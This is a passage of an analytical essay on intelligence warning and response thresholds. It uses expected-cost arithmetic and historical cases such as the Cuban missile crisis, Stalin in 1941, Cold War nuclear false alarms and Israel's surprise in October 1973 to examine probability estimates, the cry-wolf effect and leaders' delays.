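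These conclusions depend heavily on the starting odds. If the analysts had begun at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have brought them to 30 to 1 against (about 3%) in mid-September and 10 to 1 against in October. The 20-to-1 precaution would then have failed the test in September and passed it three weeks later. Zlotnick saw this weakness. The massive collection effort had covered few separate subjects, so it produced too little independent evidence to outweigh the starting guess. He suggested running the calculation several times with different figures, and thought that perhaps the best an analyst could do was to say how far the evidence had shifted the odds. A leader can also act on that shift, since a threefold rise in the odds in three weeks is a good reason to order more photographs.

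Cuba also shows that the formula leaves out the value of public proof. Even a private estimate of 95% would not have given President Kennedy the proof he needed. Photographs raised the estimated probability of missiles, but they also made confrontation more likely to succeed, because other governments could see that he was right. When a response depends on persuading others, proof changes the costs and benefits as well as p.

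### High stakes and costly responses

Under the heading "Low Probabilities and Critical Dangers", Grabo compared a forecast that a country has an even chance of finishing a road to the border within a year with a forecast that it has an even chance of attacking within a year. No leader would treat the two alike. She concluded that a warning matters to policymakers because of the possible consequences, and that some dangers deserve serious consideration, and probably action, however unlikely they are.

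She remarked that when the danger is grave, intelligence agencies take far more care over evidence and wording, which she thought correct, and are usually more cautious as well. If that means they wait for stronger evidence before warning, they are applying the formula in reverse. A larger M lowers the response threshold, and it should lower the warning threshold too, because a leader who should act at a 5% probability needs to hear about dangers at 5%.

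The case for caution is stronger if the agencies are considering what leaders might do with the warning, because the gravest attacks can also call for the most dangerous responses. An example with invented figures is a warning of nuclear attack that could lead to either of two responses. Sending bombers to dispersed airfields might do 1 unit of harm if the warning is false and prevent 200 if it is true, so the threshold is about 0.5%. Launching missiles first might do 1,000 units of harm if the warning is false, because it would start the war, and prevent 100 if it is true, so the threshold is 91%. The attack is equally serious in both cases, but the thresholds differ because a mistaken launch does far more harm than a mistaken dispersal.

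Analysts who keep quiet to prevent a rash launch also prevent the dispersal. It would be better for them to report the probability and for the leader to apply a much higher threshold to the launch than to the dispersal. This requires analysts to trust the leader to do so, and some of their caution may come from doubting that he will.

### The one percent doctrine

Vice President Dick Cheney made an extreme version of the argument that high stakes justify acting on a low probability. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

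Cheney was partly right. A 1% probability is enough to justify any measure for which a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a nuclear explosion in a city is far worse than some unnecessary interviews and surveillance. He was also right that a government need not wait for proof before responding to such a danger.

But a 1% chance justifies a much smaller response than a certainty does. If an explosion would cost 1,000 units, a measure sure to prevent it is worth up to 10 units when the probability is 1%, and up to 1,000 when the explosion is certain. Someone who treats the 1% chance as a certainty will accept responses that cost up to 100 times too much. A government that did this for a hundred separate 1% dangers would pay for a hundred maximum responses to prevent, on average, one catastrophe.

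If F stays fixed while M grows, a large enough catastrophe justifies even an expensive response at a probability of 1%. For drastic responses, though, F often grows too. Suppose a military strike would certainly remove the danger but has a 2% chance of starting a war as destructive as the attack it is meant to prevent. Then the strike is worth ordering only if the attack is more than 2% likely, whatever the size of the catastrophe, because the size appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The strike's other harms push the threshold higher.

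So the doctrine works only when officials examine the remote dangers of the response as carefully as those of the attack. They will probably find this difficult because they are briefed on the attack but may not be briefed on the consequences of the response. Grabo described a similar problem in ordinary policy work, where the intelligence system does not assess the potential consequences of failure because nobody has asked it to.

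### Whether officials can supply the probabilities

A leader can't apply a threshold of 4.8% if analysts say only that an event is "possible". Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts how they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) cites advice that analysts should routinely express uncertainty as numerical probabilities or odds. Analysts showed they could do this in an exercise described in *Sino Soviet Border Dispute*, giving a new figure each week in September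 for the chance of a Sino-Soviet war before the 29th.

One way to judge whether such figures deserve trust is to check how well calibrated people are. People are well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely turn out true about 30% of the time. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested this on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four institutions in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

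The officials were far too confident. Statements they called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between estimate and truth, so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering 50% every time.

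Officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An analyst asked only whether an attack is coming may therefore overestimate the probability, so it would be sensible to ask for the probability of each alternative as well.

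Spending two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved officials' scores. Those who read this feedback averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). They would still have scored better by always answering 50%.

These results come from quick intuitions on a survey, as Friedman acknowledges, and analysts who spend weeks on a problem may do better. According to Friedman's review of earlier work, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and found *under*confidence. Zlotnick described experiments at the University of Michigan in which people's own readings of the evidence implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but they typically offered 2 to 1. The findings are compatible because people can be too sure of what they already believe and also too slow to change their minds when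 they get new evidence.

For alert thresholds, the direction of the error matters more than its average size. The officials Friedman studied put low probabilities too low and high probabilities too high. The first error will lead officials to skip precautions that take little effort, and the second will make them too ready to launch a strike that requires a 90% probability.

But correcting warnings by his figures would be a mistake. He advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than 10%. That may suit a survey in which a large share of the statements are true, but an attack is imminent in perhaps 1 or 2% of weeks, and a leader who read every "unlikely" as 40% would be on permanent alert. Agencies would have to score their own warning judgments to learn how to adjust them, and major attacks are too rare to provide much data. They could learn more by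 also scoring forecasts of smaller events, such as whether an exercise will end on schedule, though skill at those forecasts may not carry over to warning of attacks.

Many decisions can tolerate this uncertainty. With a threshold of 4.8%, estimates of 10% and 40% both justify dispersing the fleet, so the leader can act before the analysts agree. Estimates of 2% and 8% lead to opposite orders, so the leader should press the analysts for their reasons or look for a smaller precaution that is worth taking at 2%.

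## What false alarms cost

The case for acting on small probabilities depends on false alarms doing much less harm than misses. In most of the examples so far, a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for recalling aircrews but quite wrong for launching missiles. Even an alert that costs little money can do harm that isn't counted in any budget.

### Money, work and tired forces

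A large mobilisation is expensive and disrupts the economy, as Grabo noted. Reservists leave their jobs, crews on alert miss training, and heavily used ships and aircraft need repairs sooner. An alert can therefore leave a country less ready a few weeks later, and an observant enemy can exploit this by waiting until then.

The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on how long the alert lasts. Hitler first set his attack on Western Europe for 12 November 1939 but launched it 180 days later, on 10 May 1940. Suppose a full alert costs 1 unit to start and 0.1 for each day it continues, and a miss costs 20. A week's alert then costs 1.7, so the response threshold is about 8%. A 180-day alert costs 19, which raises the threshold to about 49%.

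### The attack that Hitler kept postponing

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to believe warnings less after earlier ones seemed false. It matters a great deal if surprise usually comes from leaders' disbelief rather than a lack of warning, as Betts argued in *Surprise Attack*.

Grabo thought the months before May 1940 showed the effect about as clearly as any case. She counts 29 times that Hitler postponed the attack, often at the last minute. Colonel Hans Oster, deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date and then the postponements. He gave a week's notice of the final date, but by Grabo's account the Dutch ignored the warning and did not alert their forces. The French seem to have ignored their own intelligence service, which advised firmly on 9 May that the attack would come the next day.

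Oster's warnings were accurate when he gave them. His access was so good that he reported dates a worse source would have missed, and each cancelled date made him look less reliable. Barton Whaley, whose 1969 study of deception Grabo quotes, found that surprise was more likely after more false alerts. But he studied only operations that went ahead, so his cases can't show how often similar alarms were followed by no attack. An attacker who keeps postponing also has more time to arrange a deception.

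Belgium had gone through the same false alarms that winter and still ordered a general alert, so repeated false alarms do not always destroy belief in warnings. It surrendered anyway on 28 May, which suggests that the alert prevented little of the loss. Grabo may also be too hard on the Dutch, whose army had been mobilised since the previous August and lacked only the final increase in readiness.

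Analysts can respond to the cry-wolf effect by withholding warnings they still believe. In October 1969 the American Watch Committee began forecasting in its weekly report that North Vietnam would launch a major offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks readers had begun to question the forecast, and the committee dropped it to protect its credibility, though it still thought the forecast was right. It renewed the warning several weeks later, in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

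An enemy can also produce false alarms deliberately. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date. Analysts gave the June report no more weight than the others, and Grabo saw no reason they should have, since the sources were uncertain. She thought North Korean or Soviet intelligence might have planted most or all of the reports.

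### What experiments found

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments on the effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). His participants waited for an electric shock while a series of warnings, A, B and C, signalled that it was getting closer. He cancelled some of these threats and observed how people reacted to the next one. In different experiments he varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the shock, and whether he explained the false alarms afterwards. Participants who could protect themselves had three minutes to do so, and most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began.

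Breznitz found in experiments that a false alarm reduced both fear and protective behaviour at the next threat, and he considered the effects fairly strong and reliable. The design isolates the cause well, because the experimenter decides who gets a false alarm. But someone waiting a few minutes for a shock is in a very different position from a government watching an army for six months, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

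*Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, by James Bliss and colleagues (1995), tested 138 students on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The students tended to respond to alarms in proportion to how reliable they thought the alarms were, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

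Answering alarms only as often as they prove true can lead to large losses, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who answers every alarm responds needlessly 75 times, for a loss of 75. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random misses about 19 real dangers and responds needlessly about 19 times, for a loss of nearly 400.

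### Tornado warnings as a test

The US National Weather Service issues enough tornado warnings to test how false alarms affect the harm done by real tornadoes. About three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more expected injuries.

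They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties. They inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If so, issuing more alarms would have done as much harm as good.

Casualty figures do not show whether people had stopped heeding warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a storm that had prompted a warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. In the paper's regression, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18% for each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

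They urged significant caution about this result, and another of their findings supports that caution. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. The actual ratio did not predict these ratings after adjustment for other factors. If people don't notice how many false alarms they have had, it is hard to see how disbelief could keep them from sheltering. Some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

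One way false alarms may do harm is by reducing trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a regional survey, found that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes also damaged trust. An agency that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility may therefore lose some of it through additional misses.

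In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such harm in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. With so many respondents in counties with very high ratios, an effect may have been hard to detect.

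Trainor and colleagues report that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises that warnings become less effective at triggering early action for hazards with high false-alarm ratios, but this evidence doesn't support a claim that firm. False alarms probably do reduce belief in later warnings, but more slowly and less predictably than in the fable.

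The Weather Service nevertheless tried to reduce its false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of 2011. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. If each successful warning covers one tornado, that means about 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses for every 100 tornadoes. The change was worthwhile only if a missed tornado did less than about four times the harm of a false alarm, including the harm from lost public trust in warnings. Some of the missed storms were of little concern, so the average miss may have been less harmful than it sounds.

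None of these studies involved an opponent. *Cry Wolf* distinguishes "naive" dangers from "cynical" ones. A storm is naive because, unlike an army, it cannot wait until people have stopped listening to warnings. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be more dangerous in military warning even if the loss of belief were no greater.

### How lost belief raises the threshold

Suppose a false alarm has a direct cost of 1, a miss costs 20, and there is a 50% chance of a real attack before leaders' trust in warnings recovers. If the false alarm makes leaders 20 percentage points less likely to respond to that attack, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 20, or 2. This raises the total cost of the false alarm to 3 and the threshold to 3 ÷ 23, or 13%.

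| Fall in response to the next real warning | Cost of lost belief | Total cost of a false alarm | Response threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.0% |
| 20 points | 2 | 3 | 13.0% |
| 50 points | 5 | 6 | 23.1% |

These losses accumulate. If each false alarm took off 5 points, four of them would reduce a 90% chance of response to 70%.

Lost belief also does more harm when the danger is greater, because a leader who stops listening is exposed to the same catastrophe next time. If a miss does 200 units of harm and a false alarm still lowers the response by 20 points, the threshold for an alert is 9.5%. However large the catastrophe, the threshold never drops below about 9%. So even a terrible attack does not justify an alert at every tiny probability if false alarms make people less likely to heed later alerts.

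The calculation leaves out the loss of credibility after a miss. Including it would raise the cost of a miss and bring the threshold back down somewhat.

### Stalin's fear of provoking Germany

An alert can look like preparation to strike. Grabo warned that mobilising against an adversary who has not yet decided to attack may deter him, but may also prompt him to strike first. It can also start a cycle in which each side answers the other's precautions until they are in a war that neither wanted. Analysts who are not told what their own forces are doing add to the danger, since they may mistake an enemy's defensive reaction for an offensive move.

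Stalin gave great weight to this danger in the spring of 1941, when Germany was massing about three million men near the Soviet border. His agents, his generals and the British government all passed on warnings. In mid-June the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, asked to bring the border forces to combat readiness. Stalin refused because he thought doing so would mean war. Soviet gunners had orders not to fire on German reconnaissance aircraft.

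Stalin's reasoning was coherent. In 1914 Germany had declared war on Russia within days of Russia's general mobilisation, and in 1941 the Red Army was in the middle of a reorganisation and needed more time. Stalin also suspected that Britain, which was fighting Germany almost alone, was trying to draw him into the war. If Hitler really was undecided, or if only some of his generals wanted war, a Soviet alert might have led Germany to attack.

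But this reasoning still has to be weighed against the probability of attack. In the earlier example, an alert cost 1 unit and an attack on alerted forces did 9 units of damage. If an alert has an even chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened, the expected cost of a false alarm rises from 1 to 5.5 units and the threshold from 4.8% to about 22%. Counting a provoked war in 1941 as 20 units of damage, because the army needed another year, raises the threshold to only about 35%. By June the evidence made an attack far more likely than that.

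Earlier false alarms probably made it easier for Stalin to dismiss this evidence. German preparations were originally due to be complete by 15 May, and some of the warnings that reached Moscow gave dates that passed without an attack. Whaley named Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, among the excellent sources who lost credibility this way just before their most important reports.

Stalin also failed to distinguish provocative measures from harmless ones. He allowed some discreet preparation, including a call-up of about 800,000 reservists under cover of training. But the order to camouflage the airfields came only on 19 June, although camouflaging and dispersing aircraft would hardly have looked like the start of an invasion. An order to bring troops to readiness, with instructions to avoid provocations, went out in the last hours before the attack and reached many units too late. By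 the Soviet count, the air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on 22 June, most of them on the ground.

### When the response would be the catastrophe

Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms of attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused warning displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no attack and ended the alert.

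On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, first one and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with about five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Strictly, this false warning ended in justified calm, since nobody ordered a countermeasure.

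If leaders had responded to any of these warnings with a launch, they would have started a nuclear war. Missing a real attack is usually worse than acting on a false alarm, but the reverse is true when the response is a launch. A launch on a false alarm kills millions of people and invites retaliation. A country that holds fire during a real attack may lose the missiles in its silos, but it can still retaliate if it has missile submarines at sea.

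The strength of the evidence also matters. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning display is 1,000 times as likely to show missiles during an attack as on a day without one. If the display shows missiles, the probability of attack is still only about 1%. In the earlier illustration, that is enough to justify dispersing the bombers, which was worthwhile above about 0.5%, but not launching missiles, which was worthwhile only above 91%. The American responses of 1979 and 1980 fit that pattern, because the crews took only measures they could undo within the hour.

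Grabo accepted that in the nuclear case the fear of provoking a war could outweigh the fear of surprise. But nuclear warnings are no less worth heeding, because a leader who cannot safely launch on a 1% chance of attack has even more reason to have crews ready and another sensor to check.

### Alarms that prevented the attack

A self-negating warning is a correct warning that looks false because the response to it prevented the attack. Historians will probably record it as a false alarm unless the enemy's files later reveal the plan. Grabo remarked that a "non-event attracts no attention" and that governments can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster.

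Suppose a government orders 40 alerts over many years and an attack really is coming in 8 of those cases. If the alerts deter half of these attacks, the record will show 4 attacks and 36 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 90%. The true rate is 80%, because 4 of the supposed false alarms deterred real attacks. The analysts will still have lost some credibility over those 4 alerts.

Officials can abuse this point, because anyone who has ordered a needless alert can claim that it deterred an attack, and the claim is hard to disprove. It is more credible if the enemy's forces had reached their attack positions and withdrew after the alert, and much less credible if they never assembled. If an alert instead provokes an attack that would not otherwise have come, the alert will be wrongly recorded as justified.

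Tornado records avoid this problem because a warning cannot deter a storm, but they also count some good warnings as false. The Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if a tornado arrives outside the stated area or period, or if nobody can confirm that one occurred. For strategic warning, Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes replacing the categories of success and failure with a spectrum from full success to complete failure. That would suit an alert that delayed an attack or reduced its scale. Leaders who must set a threshold still need some estimate of how many alerts were unnecessary. They can best treat the raw count of false alarms as an upper limit, except that it omits any unnecessary alerts that provoked an attack.

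### Steps that leaders can undo

Responding in stages saves money, and it can reduce the other harms of a false alarm too. A small step that is discreet or plainly defensive gives the adversary less reason to strike first. For example, moving aircraft away from the border is less likely to provoke a first strike than moving tanks towards it. When a warning system malfunctions, a step that crews can reverse gives officers time to find the fault.

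Graded warnings may also help analysts keep their credibility. An analyst who predicts an attack without qualification looks wrong when it does not come, whereas one who gives it a 20% chance should expect no attack four times out of five. In the autumn of 1971, when North Vietnam again built up its forces in northern Laos, American analysts forecast major attacks but mostly avoided saying that they were imminent. The attacks came in mid-December, and the weeks without an attack had not contradicted the forecast. But it gave almost no indication of the date, so leaders who relied on it had to keep some precautions in place for two months.

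They also need a rule for ending an alert. The 1-unit cost of starting it can't be recovered, so only the cost of the coming week matters. That cost is 0.7 units, at 0.1 a day, and a miss costs 20, so the alert is worth keeping while the chance of attack in the coming week is above about 3.4%. A leader who ordered the alert at 8% should not cancel it merely because the estimate has slipped to 6%. If ending it might mean having to start it again a few days later, as it repeatedly would have in the winter of 1939, he should keep it going a little longer.

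## Betts on why leaders did not respond, and Israel in 1973

A response threshold is useful only if leaders apply it in time. In the surprise attacks that Betts studied, leaders usually had warning but doubted it or put off acting on it until the attack came. He developed his explanation in articles and books between 1978 and 2007. Israel in October 1973 was one of his main cases, though it fits some parts of the explanation much better than others.

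### Warned and still surprised

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that leaders made most of the worst mistakes in the famous intelligence failures, while analysts made some and the people who collect intelligence seldom did. He doubted that reorganisation could fix this, because evidence of an attack is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and reforms made after a disaster decay once the danger seems to have passed.

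In 1980 Betts complained that writers on surprise focused on improving warning, when the harder problem was getting governments to respond to the ample warning they already had. He also objected to treating surprise as all or nothing. A government may expect war but not that month, or it may learn the exact plan ten hours before the attack but need two days to assemble its army.

Leaders delay because a response has immediate drawbacks, while the harm from waiting is uncertain. Mobilising costs money, alarms voters and allies, and may provoke the enemy. Leaders can also tell themselves that they will act tomorrow if the reports get worse. Each delay may be reasonable on its own, but the risks add up. If the chance of attack is 3% a day, a leader who waits 20 days has accepted about a 46% chance of being caught unprepared. Because a call-up would last for weeks, its drawbacks should be compared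 with the risk over weeks rather than the risk for one day.

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts applied this argument to Pearl Harbor, Korea, three Arab-Israeli wars, and the German attacks of 1940 and 1941. The warnings look clearer to a historian who knows which ones were true, and Betts did not claim that they were clear when they arrived. A leader who dismissed them may have had defensible reasons.

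### Why experts miss the exception

Some of those reasons come from experts. Betts (1983), in *Warning Dilemmas*, distinguished "normal theory" from "exceptional theory". Normal theory is what specialists know about how an adversary usually behaves, and it is right most of the time. But a surprise attack often departs from usual behaviour, so the people who know the adversary best may be the most confident in a wrong judgement.

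The September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba is a good example. As far as the experts knew, it had never sent strategic missiles abroad. CIA director John McCone, who was not a specialist on the Soviet Union, suspected missiles well before there were photographs of them.

Listening to more people like McCone would bring more false alarms, because most predictions of exceptional behaviour are wrong. Betts quoted a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who had served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 96% of those years, but he missed both world wars.

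Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, made a similar point with two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace. Zeira asked which one you would believe after thousands of peaceful days. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, retells the story to explain why forecasters who predict peace win the argument. But each parrot says the same thing whether or not war is coming, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

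Counting correct forecasts is also the wrong way to choose between advisers when a missed war does much more harm than a needless alert. Suppose five of 100 crises lead to war, and leaders act on whatever their adviser says. A missed war does 20 units of harm and a needless alert does 1.

| Adviser | Forecasts right | Wars missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who always predicts peace | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
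| Outsider who predicts war 20 times, with some skill | 83 | 1 | 16 | 36 |
| Outsider who predicts war 20 times at random | 77 | 4 | 19 | 99 |

The skilled outsider has a worse record than the expert but does the country much more good. A leader who has lived through only a few crises can't tell the skilled outsider from one who is guessing, since both are usually wrong when they predict war. This is the main difficulty Betts identified, and why he did not think governments could solve the problem by replacing their experts.

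He returned to the subject in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), a collection of essays that separates the obstacles inherent in intelligence work from those created by adversaries and by careless or badly organised officials. Expertise is an inherent obstacle because the habits that usually make analysts right also sometimes mislead them. A review published by the CIA contrasted people who think the right reforms could make intelligence nearly perfect with those who, like Betts, doubt that any reform can prevent failures.

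### Israel's warnings before October 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. It held both with small standing forces and relied on reservists to fight a major war. Israeli intelligence had a theory, later known as "the concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

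In November 1972 sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt was planning to renew the fighting at the end of December. Cabinet records in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972* show that Zeira told Israel's leaders on 1 December that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, accepted the estimate but said the army still had to prepare, because President Anwar Sadat might do something illogical. Two days later Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

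These statements show that the leaders were willing to consider an attack. Elazar was preparing for an unlikely danger because it was serious, which makes sense when missing a real attack would do more harm than a false alarm. But no war came, and Zeira's estimate looked right.

New warnings arrived in the spring of 1973. According to minutes from 24 April, reported by The Jerusalem Post, Zeira told Meir and other ministers that authoritative sources expected Egypt and Syria to attack in the next month, but said Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared for war anyway, in an alert called Blue-White. The alert lasted into August, again without a war, and its cost is often put at around $10 million.

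In a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts reported that the Israeli command rated the probability of attack higher in May than in October. After May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers who had disagreed with him. This illustrates the cry-wolf effect, though the account rests on what the scholar Michael Handel told Betts privately in 1977.

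The spring alert may have wasted less money than the story suggests. Historians who have since read the minutes argue that its measures mostly served medium- and long-term needs, and that Israel called up reservists that spring for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the alert was not a trial run of the mobilisation that Israel needed in October, and some of the money paid for improvements that were still useful then. The same records also raise a problem for the concept, because Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt in April, which arguably met the condition that Israeli analysts had set for an Egyptian attack.

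By early October the evidence was much stronger than in May. Air photographs showed about 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. King Hussein of Jordan had flown secretly to Israel on 25 September and warned Meir about the Syrian deployments. According to Brookings, he had given no warning when he met Israeli officials in May and August. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria.

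Israeli analysts could explain Egypt's moves as a military exercise. Egypt had held exercises along the canal before, and its newspapers had announced another for 1 to 7 October. But an exercise could not explain the Syrian tanks or the departing Soviet families. When Arye Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, briefed Meir on 3 October, he reminded her that his service had been right in May, and he again rated the risk of war as low.

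Avi Shlaim concluded in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) that Israeli intelligence had ample and accurate information about what the Arab armies were doing but misread what they intended. Knowing an enemy's actions and understanding its intentions are easy to confuse after the event, and most arguments over whether a government "had warning" depend on which of these the speaker means.

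### The last thirty hours

On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced both fronts, although Zeira still judged war extremely unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a study of how the army managed risk, credits Elazar with a clear approach to risk. But he did not call up the reserves that day. He and Dayan underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until reservists arrived. On the Golan, the regular army had fewer than 200 tanks facing about 1,400.

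At 3:50 the next morning, on Yom Kippur, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from the head of the Mossad. Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, had told him in London that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind at the last minute, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

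At about eight o'clock Elazar asked for an extensive mobilisation of the reserves. Dayan, the defence minister, proposed a partial one, so even with odds of 99 to 1 he wanted to hold back some of the response. Meir sided with Elazar because she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position if war came. That evening, Dayan all but explicitly defended a demand for proof when he explained on television why Israel had not mobilised its reserves before it was certain that war would break out.

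The leaders also considered a pre-emptive air strike, which Elazar favoured. Meir turned it down because she expected to need American diplomatic support and weapons, and feared losing both if Israel seemed to have started the war. As she later told her ministers, "Try and explain afterwards that it was perfectly clear that we would be attacked." More certainty would not have changed her decision, because striking first would have caused the diplomatic harm even if Marwan was right. She needed evidence that would convince Washington, much as Kennedy had needed photographs in 1962.

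The attack began at about 1:50 in the afternoon, four hours before the Israelis expected it and ten hours after the telephone call. Israel's plans had counted on 48 hours of warning. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* reports that by the end of the war, 2,688 Israeli soldiers were dead, and more than 1,000 tanks and hundreds of aircraft were destroyed or damaged. Many of those losses would have occurred in any war on that scale, so surprise caused only part of them, and nobody can measure that part well.

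### Which threshold failed

Betts argues that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, but in Israel in 1973 they believed an incorrect one, at least until the final morning. Betts acknowledged this in a note, where he attributed the failure largely to people disregarding warning signs that contradicted finished intelligence playing down the possibility of war.

The first failure was therefore in the analysts' estimate of how likely an attack was. Zeira and Shalev had noticed the signs, but gave them far too little weight against a theory that had served them well.

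Their warning threshold failed as well. A leader who might act on a small risk needs to hear about small risks promptly and to know how unsure the analysts are. Zeira instead tried to settle the question himself. He chose not to switch on some of Israel's most sensitive listening devices, which might have told him more. Shalev wrote to the official inquiry that Zeira had also delayed the distribution of dramatic intelligence gathered on the last night. Shalev had his own reputation to protect, so his account may not be fully reliable, but if it is accurate, Zeira held back the kind of report that leaders most needed.

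The leaders made a different mistake: they misjudged the losses more than the probability of war. If the regular army could hold the line alone for two days, calling up the reserves early would avert only modest damage, so it made sense to wait for stronger evidence. But if the army was likely to break, a much smaller chance of war justified the call-up. Suppose a full call-up cost 100 units and the leaders thought it would avert 200 units of loss in a war. Their threshold for ordering it would be a 50% chance of war, but if it would really have averted 1,000 units, the right threshold was 10%.

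With those figures, a leader told that the chance of war was 2% would have kept the reservists at home under either threshold. If the analysts had raised their estimate to 30%, leaders who trusted the regular army would still have waited. Correcting either mistake alone would not have been enough. The figures are invented, but they show why arguments over whether the analysts or the politicians failed in 1973 remain unresolved.

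The official inquiry still had to assign blame. On 21 November 1973, the government set up a commission under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court. It held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses that winter, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. In a partial report on 1 April 1974, the commission blamed Zeira and Shalev for clinging to the concept and recommended removing them and Elazar. It found no fault with Dayan, who "was not required to order further cautionary measures" beyond those the General Staff proposed, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilise.

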